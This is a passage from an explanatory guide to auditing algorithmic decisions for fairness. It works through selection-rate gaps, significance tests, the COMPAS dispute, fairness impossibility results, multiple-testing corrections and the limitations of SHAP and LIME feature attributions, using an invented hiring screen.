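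Ojewale and colleagues also found no tool designed to help auditors with data management. A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant, whether to join them and which metrics to draw from them. The invented replay involves the same kind of work, because an auditor can't use a fairness library to find out that 15 mismatches came from a threshold the employer changed in March.

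The catalogue probably misses tools from outside North America and Europe, because the researchers searched mainly in English and recruited interviewees largely through their own contacts. It also ends in September 2023. But *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a later workshop paper based on the interviews and a catalogue of over 400 tools, describes the same shortages of tools for finding harms, communicating results and supporting advocacy.

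The workshop paper also criticises the evaluation tools for often testing models in only one language. Its author helped build tests in six languages and found that large language models performed considerably differently across those languages. An employer that uses such a model to screen CVs could therefore pass an audit based on English applications and still misjudge people who apply in Spanish. Fairlearn would calculate their selection rate correctly if the auditor entered them as a group, but the auditor would first have to suspect that language matters.

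## Measuring disparities between groups

Once the software has produced counts for each group, the auditor has to decide which rates to use in answering the written question and estimate how much of any gap could be due to chance.

### The gap in selection rates

The hypothetical screen selected 1,000 of 2,000 applicants in group A (50%) and 190 of 500 in group B (38%), so the impact ratio is 0.76 (38% ÷ 50%).

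The log covers everyone who applied from January to June, so the 12-point gap in those months is a fact and needs no test. An auditor runs a test to learn about the process behind the log. If the screen selected both groups at the same underlying rate, a batch of 2,500 applicants could still show a gap by luck, and the test measures how often it would be this large. Bommasani and colleagues used the standard method, a pooled two-proportion z-test:

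1. Calculate the selection rate for everyone together: p = 1,190 ÷ 2,500 = 0.476.
2. Calculate the standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance: √[p(1 − p)(1/2,000 + 1/500)] = 0.025.
3. Divide the gap by the standard error: z = 0.12 ÷ 0.025 = 4.8.

By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, because chance alone produces such a value only 5% of the time. Chance would produce a z as extreme as 4.8 fewer than twice in a million batches.

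The impact ratio is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval shows which long-run ratios fit the data reasonably well. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, so the auditor takes ln(0.76) = −0.274 and calculates its standard error:

√[(1 − 0.38)/190 + (1 − 0.50)/1,000] = 0.061

Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.061 and converting back gives an interval of about 0.67 to 0.86. The interval excludes 1, which is evidence of a real gap, but it includes 0.8. If the long-run ratio were exactly 0.8, about one batch in five would have a ratio of 0.76 or less. At the same selection rates, the employer would need almost 14,000 applicants for the whole interval to fall below 0.8.

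Bommasani and colleagues count a disparity as adverse impact if the ratio of selection rates is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. The screen meets both conditions. But the z-test only tests whether the selection rates differ, so a significant result does not establish that the long-run ratio is below 0.8. The auditor should report the ratio with its confidence interval.

### What the other rates add

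With labels showing who is qualified, the auditor can also calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified people the screen selects, and precision, which is the share of selected people who are qualified. The same z-test works for each rate, using only the people in its denominator.

| Metric | Group A | Group B | z | What an auditor relying on it alone would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
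| Selection rate | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 190 of 500 (38%) | 4.8 | The screen selects group B much less often |
| True positive rate | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 1.6 | Qualified people in group B may do slightly worse, but chance could explain it |
| False positive rate | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 40 of 300 (13%) | 2.6 | Unqualified people in group A get through more often |
| Precision | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 150 of 190 (79%) | 0.3 | Being selected means about the same in both groups |

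The second row does not establish a gap in true positive rates, but it does not rule out a serious one either, so it is not evidence of equal treatment. Group B has only 200 qualified applicants, and the 95% interval for the 5-point gap runs from 1.5 points in group B's favour to 11.5 points against it.

The false positive rates are easy to overlook in hiring, since an unqualified person who gets an interview is unlikely to complain. Here they help to explain the gap in selection rates, because a group's selection rate combines both kinds of outcome:

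selection rate = share qualified × true positive rate + share unqualified × false positive rate

Group B's selection rate is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.133 = 0.38. If the screen had selected qualified and unqualified people in group B as often as it did in group A, the rate would have been 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. So about half of the 12-point gap arises because fewer people in group B have the label "qualified". The other half arises because the screen selects people in group B less often than people in group A with the same label. An employer could try to defend the first half, but only if the label is sound.

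Reducing one disparity between groups can increase another. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, trained neural networks to predict which people in a US census dataset earned over $50,000. With an ordinary network, selection rates for men and women differed by 17 percentage points and true positive rates by 7.5. Training a version to equalise selection rates reduced the difference in selection rates to 0.4 points but increased the difference in true positive rates to 32.

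### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over which metric to use concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with arrest records for the following two years, and counted any score above 4 as higher risk. As in fraud detection, the people with grounds to complain are the false positives, in this case defendants rated higher risk who were not arrested again within two years.

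| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate (share rearrested) | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, reanalysed the data and rejected that conclusion, as Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* recounts. Northpointe argued largely from precision, saying that a higher-risk score was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. On the counts above, the 4-point difference in precision has a z of about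 1.96, so the claim of equal precision is borderline at this cut-off.

Some of the dispute was about technical errors, but the central conflict would exist even with perfect data. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* acknowledges overlapping time periods for four of 10,985 defendants in a separate analysis, though the overlap did not change that analysis's result. Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a more important mistake in the two-year datasets, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

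Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV its precision, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of n people with base rate p, the true positives number n × p × (1 − FNR). Multiplying by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV gives the false positives, and dividing those by the n × (1 − p) people with a negative label gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

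The same thing happens in hiring. If the invented screen had selected qualified and unqualified people in group B at the same rates as in group A, it would have chosen 160 qualified and 60 unqualified people from that group. Its precision would then have been 73% for group B and 80% for group A.

Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates could affect sentences in a hypothetical court that gives every defendant rated low-risk one year and every defendant rated high-risk three. With ProPublica's rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants. This is the two-year difference in penalties multiplied by the 21-point gap in false positive rates.

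### Calibration and equal errors

Some of Northpointe's defenders appealed to calibration instead. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, the share of people who turn out positive at each score matches that score, so about 70% of those who score 0.7 turn out positive. A score is balanced if people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and the same is true of people who turn out negative. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can be both calibrated and balanced only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

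A small calculation shows why. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Take the invented groups, where 50% and 40% are qualified. Suppose qualified people average x in both groups, and unqualified people average y. Then

- Group A: 0.5 = 0.5x + 0.5y
- Group B: 0.4 = 0.4x + 0.6y

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many other solutions.

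Near misses do not escape the problem entirely. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to satisfying all the conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put a size on what remains. For a score that is calibrated over the whole population,

error imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (group B's share of the positives − its share of the negatives).

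The two terms on the left are weighted averages of the gaps between groups. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". An employer that adjusts a model without making it more accurate can only move unfairness between the two terms, while a more accurate model reduces the total. If the invented screen's decisions are treated as a score of 0.80 for everyone it selects and 0.19 for everyone it rejects, about 57% of its budget is error imbalance and 43% is miscalibration. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so a small budget does not guarantee that every gap is small.

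Despite the impossibility results, calibrated scores can, under certain conditions, produce decisions with equal error rates across groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar that achieves this. The two are compatible because calibration concerns every score, while error rates concern which side of the threshold people fall on. By Chouldechova's equation, though, precision at that threshold will still differ between groups with different base rates.

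Which metric matters most depends on who could be harmed and who uses the output. A judge who reads the scores needs them to be calibrated, so that the same score indicates the same risk for every group of defendants. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. According to ProPublica, 47.5% of women with a high-risk score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. False positive rates matter more to people whom the tool might wrongly flag.

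The label for COMPAS was a new arrest. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still reproduce that bias.

Adding more metrics to an audit cannot prove that a model is fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another, as long as the groups' data differ at all, even if their base rates are equal. This is a demanding standard, because any difference in the data counts as a potential violation, even one nobody would object to, such as how far applicants live from the office. An auditor can reasonably use a short list of metrics, but should explain why they suit the decision.

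### Small groups and intersections

Suppose the screen selects three of ten applicants from a third group. The Wilson interval for the selection rate, a confidence interval that suits small samples, runs from 11% to 60%, so the auditor has learned very little about how the screen treats that group.

An audit can miss a disparity even when the groups look reasonably large. If the employer had received a tenth as many applications, with 100 of 200 people selected from group A and 19 of 50 from group B, the impact ratio would still be 0.76, but z would be 1.5, which is not significant. With a true gap of 12 points, an audit of that size has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding a significant result. The true gap would have to be about 22 points for that chance to reach 80%. Auditors who report "no significant disparity" should also state how large a gap their test could reliably have detected.

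Intersections of traits make groups smaller still, but leaving them out can hide a disparity completely. Consider a different screen:

| | Men | Women | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 of 100 selected | 40 of 100 selected | 50% |
| Group B | 40 of 100 selected | 60 of 100 selected | 50% |
| Both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In group A, the screen selects women at 0.67 times the rate of men, and in group B it selects men at 0.67 times the rate of women. An auditor who compared only A with B and men with women would miss this, because both comparisons show identical selection rates.

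Checking every intersection of groups quickly becomes impractical. Five racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and two disability categories make 80 combinations. With 2,500 applicants, the average combination would contain about 31 people. It is better to choose a few intersections in advance, using what is known about the job and the people affected, and to publish the counts for the rest.

### Gaps that pooling hides

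Combining jobs can make a gap appear where none exists within any single job, as the earlier warehouse and office example showed. It can also do the reverse, as it did at pymetrics. Suppose another employer's figures were:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 500 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Office | 300 of 1,500 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
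| Both jobs | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 1.00 |

The screen selects a smaller share of applicants from group B than from group A for both jobs. However, half of group B applied for the warehouse job, which has the higher selection rate, compared with only a quarter of group A. These two effects cancel out in the overall selection rates.

Testing each job separately solves this problem but weakens the tests. In the table, z is 3.6 for the warehouse and only 1.7 for the office, although the ratio is the same. The auditor can instead use a Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares the groups within each job and then adds up the results. If group membership made no difference within either job, group B would have had about 150 people selected in total. It had 120, and the combined z is 3.8. This works well for an employer with many small jobs if the gaps mostly run in the same direction.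 Otherwise, they can cancel here as well.

### Many tests at once

An auditor who tests 20 jobs with no underlying disparity has a 64% chance of at least one significant result, if the tests are independent. To correct for this, the auditor needs each test's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the underlying rates were equal. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

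The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. To keep it at 5% across ten jobs, the auditor would:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the job at rank i a limit of (i ÷ 10) × 0.05.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Flag that job and every job ranked above it in the list.

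| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.350 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.580 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.050 | No | No |

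The procedure flags five jobs. It still flags the third, which exceeds its own limit, because the fifth is within its limit. Without a correction, the auditor would have flagged six.

The Holm correction is stricter than Benjamini-Hochberg because it limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 10, the next with 0.05 ÷ 9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In this example, Holm flags only two jobs. Benjamini-Hochberg is the better choice for deciding which jobs to investigate further, since a few false alarms do little harm at that stage. An auditor who intends to publicly accuse an employer over a particular job might prefer Holm.

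Correcting for multiple comparisons can change an audit's findings substantially. At pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues tested 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction reduced the share of positions with adverse impact from 17.6% to 10.6%, and for Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%. They add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator may investigate employers selectively.

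### Testing with a limited number of queries

The tests so far assume that the auditor already has the data. An auditor who must query a live system one case at a time would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Repeating an ordinary z-test after every query and stopping at the first significant result is invalid, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed a sequential test for this situation. The auditor sets a tolerance for the gap and draws cases in random order. After each answer, the auditor finds the best-fitting pair of selection rates whose gap is within the tolerance, and the best-fitting pair whose gap exceeds it. The test statistic is the logarithm of how many times as likely the data are under the second pair as under the first. If it reaches 2.77, meaning 16 times as likely, the auditor declares a violation. If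 it falls to −1.56, the auditor declares compliance. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the cases run out, the result is inconclusive.

If the auditor calculated the statistic from all 2,500 decisions in the invented screen, it would be about 4.0 with a 5-point tolerance, which would indicate a violation. With a 10-point tolerance, it would be about 0.3, and the result would be inconclusive.

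The experiments used two census datasets, one from California and the other known as Adult, with a 5-point tolerance and 20 runs per setting. Pitsiorlas and colleagues compared auditors who saw only decisions with auditors who saw scores or log-odds. These are the average numbers of queries for their larger network:

| Gap tested | True gap | Decisions | Scores | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, California | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
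| Selection rate, Adult | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| True positive rate, California | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | Usually inconclusive |
| True positive rate, Adult | 7.5 points | Usually inconclusive | Usually inconclusive | Usually inconclusive |

The test found large violations quickly but often could not resolve gaps near the tolerance. True positive rates were harder to test because only people with a positive label count toward them. With decisions alone, the test gave a wrong verdict for only one of the models, in 10% of runs. More often, it failed by giving no verdict. For the California selection rates, it reached the right verdict in 75% of runs, while a conventional test using all 4,000 queries was right every time.

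Tests on scores and log-odds can need fewer queries, but they compare group averages, which can differ even when selection rates do not. Their stopping limits also do not guarantee exact error rates, as Pitsiorlas and colleagues acknowledge. A sequential test suits an auditor who pays for each query or risks being blocked, but an auditor who already has a complete log should use all of it.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents k-ALeBi, a method for finding the largest gap in selection rates between any two of several groups. Each query sends the vendor data on one person from each group. The vendor returns only the differences between the decisions, which show whether the model selected the person from group A and rejected the one from group B, did the reverse, or treated both alike. Averaged over many queries, these differences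 equal the gaps in selection rates, regardless of how the auditor pairs people.

To save queries, the auditor starts with every pattern of differences that a model of the assumed type could produce, and queries the model about a set of people only if the remaining patterns give different results for them. Each answer eliminates the patterns that do not fit it. The auditor then calculates the gaps from a pattern that fits all the answers.

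Ajarra and Basu tested this on COMPAS data, German credit records and student data, using three types of model. After 1,000 queries, k-ALeBi's estimates were generally closer to the true gap than those from simple random sampling or from a method that first reconstructs the model. Reconstruction could reach almost zero error, but only when it recovered the model. On COMPAS, k-ALeBi's error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for an earlier query-saving method. Such precision has little practical value by itself, because the limited number of applicants gives the invented screen's gap a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

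More usefully, the vendor reveals less about its model, which could weaken the trade-secrets argument against outside audits. Another version handles dishonest answers by sending several similar queries and taking the most common reply, though this works only if fewer than half of the replies are wrong. For both versions, the auditor must know roughly what type of model the vendor uses, and the vendor must build an interface that returns comparisons.

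### Tracing a disparity through the pipeline

A classifier's final decisions may be the hardest place to detect a disparity, because some error rates are calculated from only a small part of the data. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, tested three stages of MTikGuard, a classifier that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children. They rebuilt it from its published description and ran it on 790 clips. Of these, 482 were in Vietnamese, 234 were in English and 74 had no language the software could identify.

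At the decision stage, the classifier wrongly flagged two of 12 safe clips in an unidentified language (16.7%) and four of 46 in English (8.7%). Fisher's exact test, which works for very small counts, gave a p-value of 0.59. With so few clips, the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

Subasi and Chudziak then looked at the classifier's internal representations, the numbers it computes from the text and video before combining them. A simple model could predict a clip's language group from the text numbers far better than chance, but not from the video numbers. This is weak evidence of a problem, since we would expect a system that reads text to distinguish Vietnamese from English. It does not show that the classifier uses language to decide what to flag.

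They also tried removing one input at a time. Without video, the gap in false positive rates vanished, but only because the classifier then flagged every clip. An auditor who checked the gap but not the accuracy might have concluded that video caused the bias.

The clearest result came from the input stage. The classifier splits speech and on-screen text into fragments called word pieces, reads at most 64 of them, and discards the rest. The typical Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text, and the typical English clip kept 76.2%. The amount of text extracted did not differ significantly, but Vietnamese text produced 6.9% more word pieces per character. After a Holm correction, the difference in retained text was narrowly significant (p = 0.042) and the difference in word pieces per character clearly so.

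This shows unequal treatment at a specific step that an engineer could easily change, but it does not show that the unequal treatment caused anyone's video to be wrongly flagged. Testing that would require retraining the classifier with a higher limit and checking whether its decisions change, which Subasi and Chudziak leave for future work.

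## What feature explanations show and where they mislead

An auditor who has measured a gap between groups will want to know which inputs produced it. SHAP and LIME calculate feature attributions, which are numbers that represent how much each input moved a model's output from a reference value. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles and found that claims about how explanations help fairness were often vague or went beyond what the tools can do. They also point out that an auditor can check a group metric from the rates alone, without an explanation tool.

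### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who worked together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between one applicant's score and the average score of the background data.

Let M be the number of inputs and S any set of them. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the rest take their values from the background cases. The SHAP value of input j is

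φ_j = the sum, over every set S that leaves out j, of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)].

The last bracket is the change in the score when j is added to the inputs in S. The fraction before it is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. A SHAP value is therefore the input's average contribution over all orderings.

When inputs interact, the effect of adding one depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose a model gives 1 point to applicants who have both a degree and five years' experience, and 0 to everyone else. In the background data, half the people have a degree, half have the experience, and the two are unrelated, so the average score is 0.25. For an applicant who has both, adding the degree first raises the expected score by 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.5. Adding it second raises the score by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1. The degree's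 SHAP value is the average of these two increases, 0.375, and so is the value for experience.

The two values and the average score add up to the applicant's score: 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley's rule combines it with two other properties: an absent input gets a value of zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof determines each input's value once v is fixed, but not how v should treat missing inputs. Many of the problems below come from that choice.

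Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, because 30 inputs form more than a billion sets. SHAP therefore estimates the values from samples or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. The shortcut for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, is

φ_j = weight of j × (the applicant's value for j − the background average of j).

### How LIME fits a local model

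LIME explains a prediction by imitating the model near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Create many altered versions of the case.
2. Run the model on each and record the scores.
3. Give each version a weight of exp(−D² ÷ σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.
4. Choose a small number of inputs and fit a linear model to the scores, minimising the sum of weight × (model's score − linear model's score)².

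The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear model will be faithful if the classifier behaves in a complicated way even close to the case. The auditor can measure how well the linear model fits the classifier near that case and should report the result with the coefficients.

LIME's values do not have to add up to the score. Lundberg and Lee show that its usual settings for distance and complexity can violate local accuracy or consistency, and that the same kind of regression produces Shapley values if it uses different weights. Kernel SHAP, one of SHAP's estimation methods, uses those weights.

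SHAP and LIME can produce different results for the same applicant without either being faulty. Suppose a screening model adds 0.3 to the score of anyone with more than five years' experience, and half the background cases have that much. An applicant with 12 years' experience gets a SHAP value of 0.15 for experience, which is the 0.3 bonus minus the average bonus of 0.15. If LIME samples only people with 11 to 13 years' experience, they all get the bonus, so the LIME coefficient for experience is zero. The results differ because SHAP compares the applicant with the background average, while LIME here measures the effect of a small change in experience.

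### Partial dependence and counterfactual explanations

A partial dependence plot describes the whole model instead of one case. The auditor sets one input to the same value for everyone, averages the model's scores and repeats this for other values. Averaging can hide differences between groups. If experience helps warehouse applicants and hurts office applicants by the same amount, and the groups are equally large, the plot for experience is flat.

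A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed a decision, such as "six more months' experience would have led to selection". It is useful to a rejected applicant because it concerns the decision itself. But several such changes usually exist, and whoever chooses which one to show can leave out an embarrassing one, such as moving to another postcode. A counterfactual query, by contrast, is a test in which the auditor changes only a signal of a protected trait.

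### Splitting a gap between groups

Attributions add up, so an auditor can average them within each group and divide a gap in scores among the inputs. Suppose groups A and B in the invented hiring screen are racial groups, and the screen calculates

score = 0.6 x1 + 0.4 x2.

Here x1 is the result of a skills test, and x2 is a "reliability rating" that the vendor derives from the applicant's postcode. The vendor has rescaled both so that each averages zero over all 2,500 applicants. With all applicants as background data, each SHAP value is the input multiplied by its weight.

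| Input | Average, group A | Average, group B | Average SHAP value, A | Average SHAP value, B | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (skills test) | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| x2 (from postcode) | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.04 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 0.07 | −0.28 | 0.35 |

Group A scores 0.35 higher on average, with 0.15 of the gap coming through the skills test and 0.20 through the postcode rating. Race is not an input, so it receives no attribution. An auditor who approved the screen because race was absent from the chart would have missed the gap, even though the chart accounts for all of it.

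The split shows where in the formula the gap arises. It does not show who lost a job because of the postcode rating, or whether the rating is justified, which depends on how well it predicts job performance. The cause of the difference in x2 is also unknown. It could be residential segregation, poor data on some districts, or the vendor's decision about what counts as reliable. The skills test needs the same scrutiny, because it could also be biased.

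### Proxies and faulty labels

A chart may highlight one input when the fault is somewhere else. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* shows this with 10,000 simulated loan applicants, about half of them women. Their true risk of default does not depend on sex, so any gap in predicted risk between men and women must come from an error introduced by the simulation.

In one simulation, the records missed some of the women's defaults. This produced no significant gap at first, because none of the model's four inputs was correlated with sex. The simulation then added a fifth input that was correlated with sex, a score for purchases from "brand X". The model used it to reproduce the error in the labels, a gap appeared, and SHAP attributed the gap to the purchase score. The purchase data was accurate, so an auditor who told the lender to collect better purchase data would have left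 the fault, the missing defaults, in place.

In another simulation, women's incomes were under-reported, and SHAP correctly traced the gap to reported income. According to the guide, the chart would also have pointed to income if women had really earned less. An auditor would have to compare reported incomes with another record, such as tax returns, to tell the two situations apart.

SHAP's guide suggests a way to separate faulty labels from faulty inputs: add sex to the model and retrain it. In the simulation, the share of the gap attributed to the purchase score then moved to sex, while the share from an under-reported job history did not change. The result is harder to interpret with real data, because sex could also stand in for real differences that the other inputs fail to measure. The method also requires the training data, and the retrained model is not the one that made the decisions.

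Inputs can also affect each other. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) notes that splitting a disparity into contributions ignores possible causal relationships between the inputs. If poorer districts have weaker schools, some of the 0.15 attributed to the skills test is also due to where people live. The table would look the same whether or not that was true.

*Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes a measure for auditors who have only a log of decisions and can't run the model on altered cases. It calculates how much information about the protected trait appears in both an input and the decisions. This can expose a potential proxy, but an input that the model ignores may also score highly because it resembles one that the model uses. The method is therefore better for choosing which inputs to investigate than for showing what the model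 did.

### Correlated inputs

SHAP involves a similar choice. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish two common ways to define v(S), which agree only if the inputs are independent. The interventional version, used in the calculations above, fills in missing inputs from the background cases regardless of the applicant's other values. The conditional version uses values typical of people who share the applicant's known values.

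Suppose the vendor also records commuting distance, x3, which the screen ignores but which matches x2 exactly after rescaling. For an applicant with x2 = −0.6, the postcode rating lowers the score by 0.24. The interventional version attributes the whole reduction to x2 and none to x3. The conditional version attributes −0.12 to each, because anyone who knows x3 also knows x2.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, but suggested assuming that inputs are independent to simplify the calculation. The interventional version is generally better for an auditor asking how a classifier used its inputs, because it assigns a value of zero to any input the model ignores. But it runs the model on combinations of inputs that no real applicant would have, such as an age of 22 and 30 years' experience. The training data contained no such people, so the model's scores for them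 may be arbitrary.

Correlated inputs can also make a proxy's contribution look small. Suppose the vendor replaced 0.4 x2 with 0.2 x2 + 0.2 x3. Every applicant's score would stay the same, but x2 and x3 would each account for only 0.10 of the gap between the groups. The skills test, at 0.15, would move to the top of the chart. With ten inputs derived from the postcode, each might account for only 0.02. Auditors should therefore group inputs that measure similar things and add up their attributions before ranking them.

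### The choice of background data

Attributions are measured relative to the background data. For example, applicant P from group B has x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.6. P's score is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06 in every row below.

| Background data | Average score of the background | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.24 |
| Group A only | 0.07 | 0.27 | −0.28 |
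| Group B only | −0.28 | 0.42 | −0.08 |

The postcode rating is the most important input when the comparison is with group A, but it hardly seems to matter when the comparison is with group B, because most people in group B also have a low rating. All three rows are calculated correctly and pass SHAP's check that the values add up.

For a linear model, the way the gap between groups divides among the inputs depends less on the background data than these individual explanations do. If the auditor uses the same background data for both groups, the background averages cancel and x2 still contributes 0.20 to the gap. But if the auditor explains each group against its own members, every input has an average attribution of zero in both groups. The whole gap is then the difference between the two starting points, 0.07 and −0.28, which bar charts of attributions often leave out.

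Using all applicants is a reasonable default for an audit, since they are the people who competed for the job. But if group A makes up 80% of them, the average mostly reflects group A. An auditor can show how much this matters by repeating the calculation with equal numbers from each group.

### When methods and models disagree

Data scientists regularly run into conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another.

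Krishna and colleagues then measured this disagreement among six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. One experiment used a neural network trained on seven inputs from the COMPAS data to predict whether the tool had rated a defendant high-risk. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 inputs, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simpler type of model.

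These results make explanations look less reliable than they are, because some of the methods measure different things. Four of the six use gradients, the slopes that describe how fast the output changes as an input changes. Two report roughly the slope itself, and they agreed strongly with each other. The other two multiply slopes by the size of the input relative to a reference value. They also agreed with each other, but not with the first two. When the slope is steep but the defendant is close to the reference value, the first two methods give the input a large number and the other two give it a small one.

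The way people resolved the disagreement is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses about how they resolve such conflicts, participants either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When Kernel SHAP was one of the options, they chose it in about two-thirds of disagreements.

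SHAP has some practical advantages over LIME. Ferrara tried both in a method that uses explanations to check for unequal treatment, and SHAP gave more stable results on synthetic data. LIME also needed more computing power because it draws samples and fits a new model for each case. But a stable method can still be misleading, because stability only means that its results change little from run to run.

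*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could help a developer who wants to give customers one clear explanation, but it is little use to someone auditing a deployed system. Agreement between methods also would not prove that they were right.

Different models can also produce different explanations for the same decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP values for models that made identical predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' attributions was below 0.5. Models of different types, such as tree models and linear ones, disagreed more often than models of the same type. In one example, both types rate a defendant high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions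 in the tree model and age in the linear one.

Thackshanaramana treats this as a lottery in which the explanation depends on the developer's choice of model. That complaint is fair from the defendant's point of view, but the attributions may still be right, since two models can reach the same verdict by different calculations. An auditor who cannot get the employer's model might train a substitute on its logged decisions and explain that instead. Even if the substitute matched every decision, its attributions could point to the wrong inputs.

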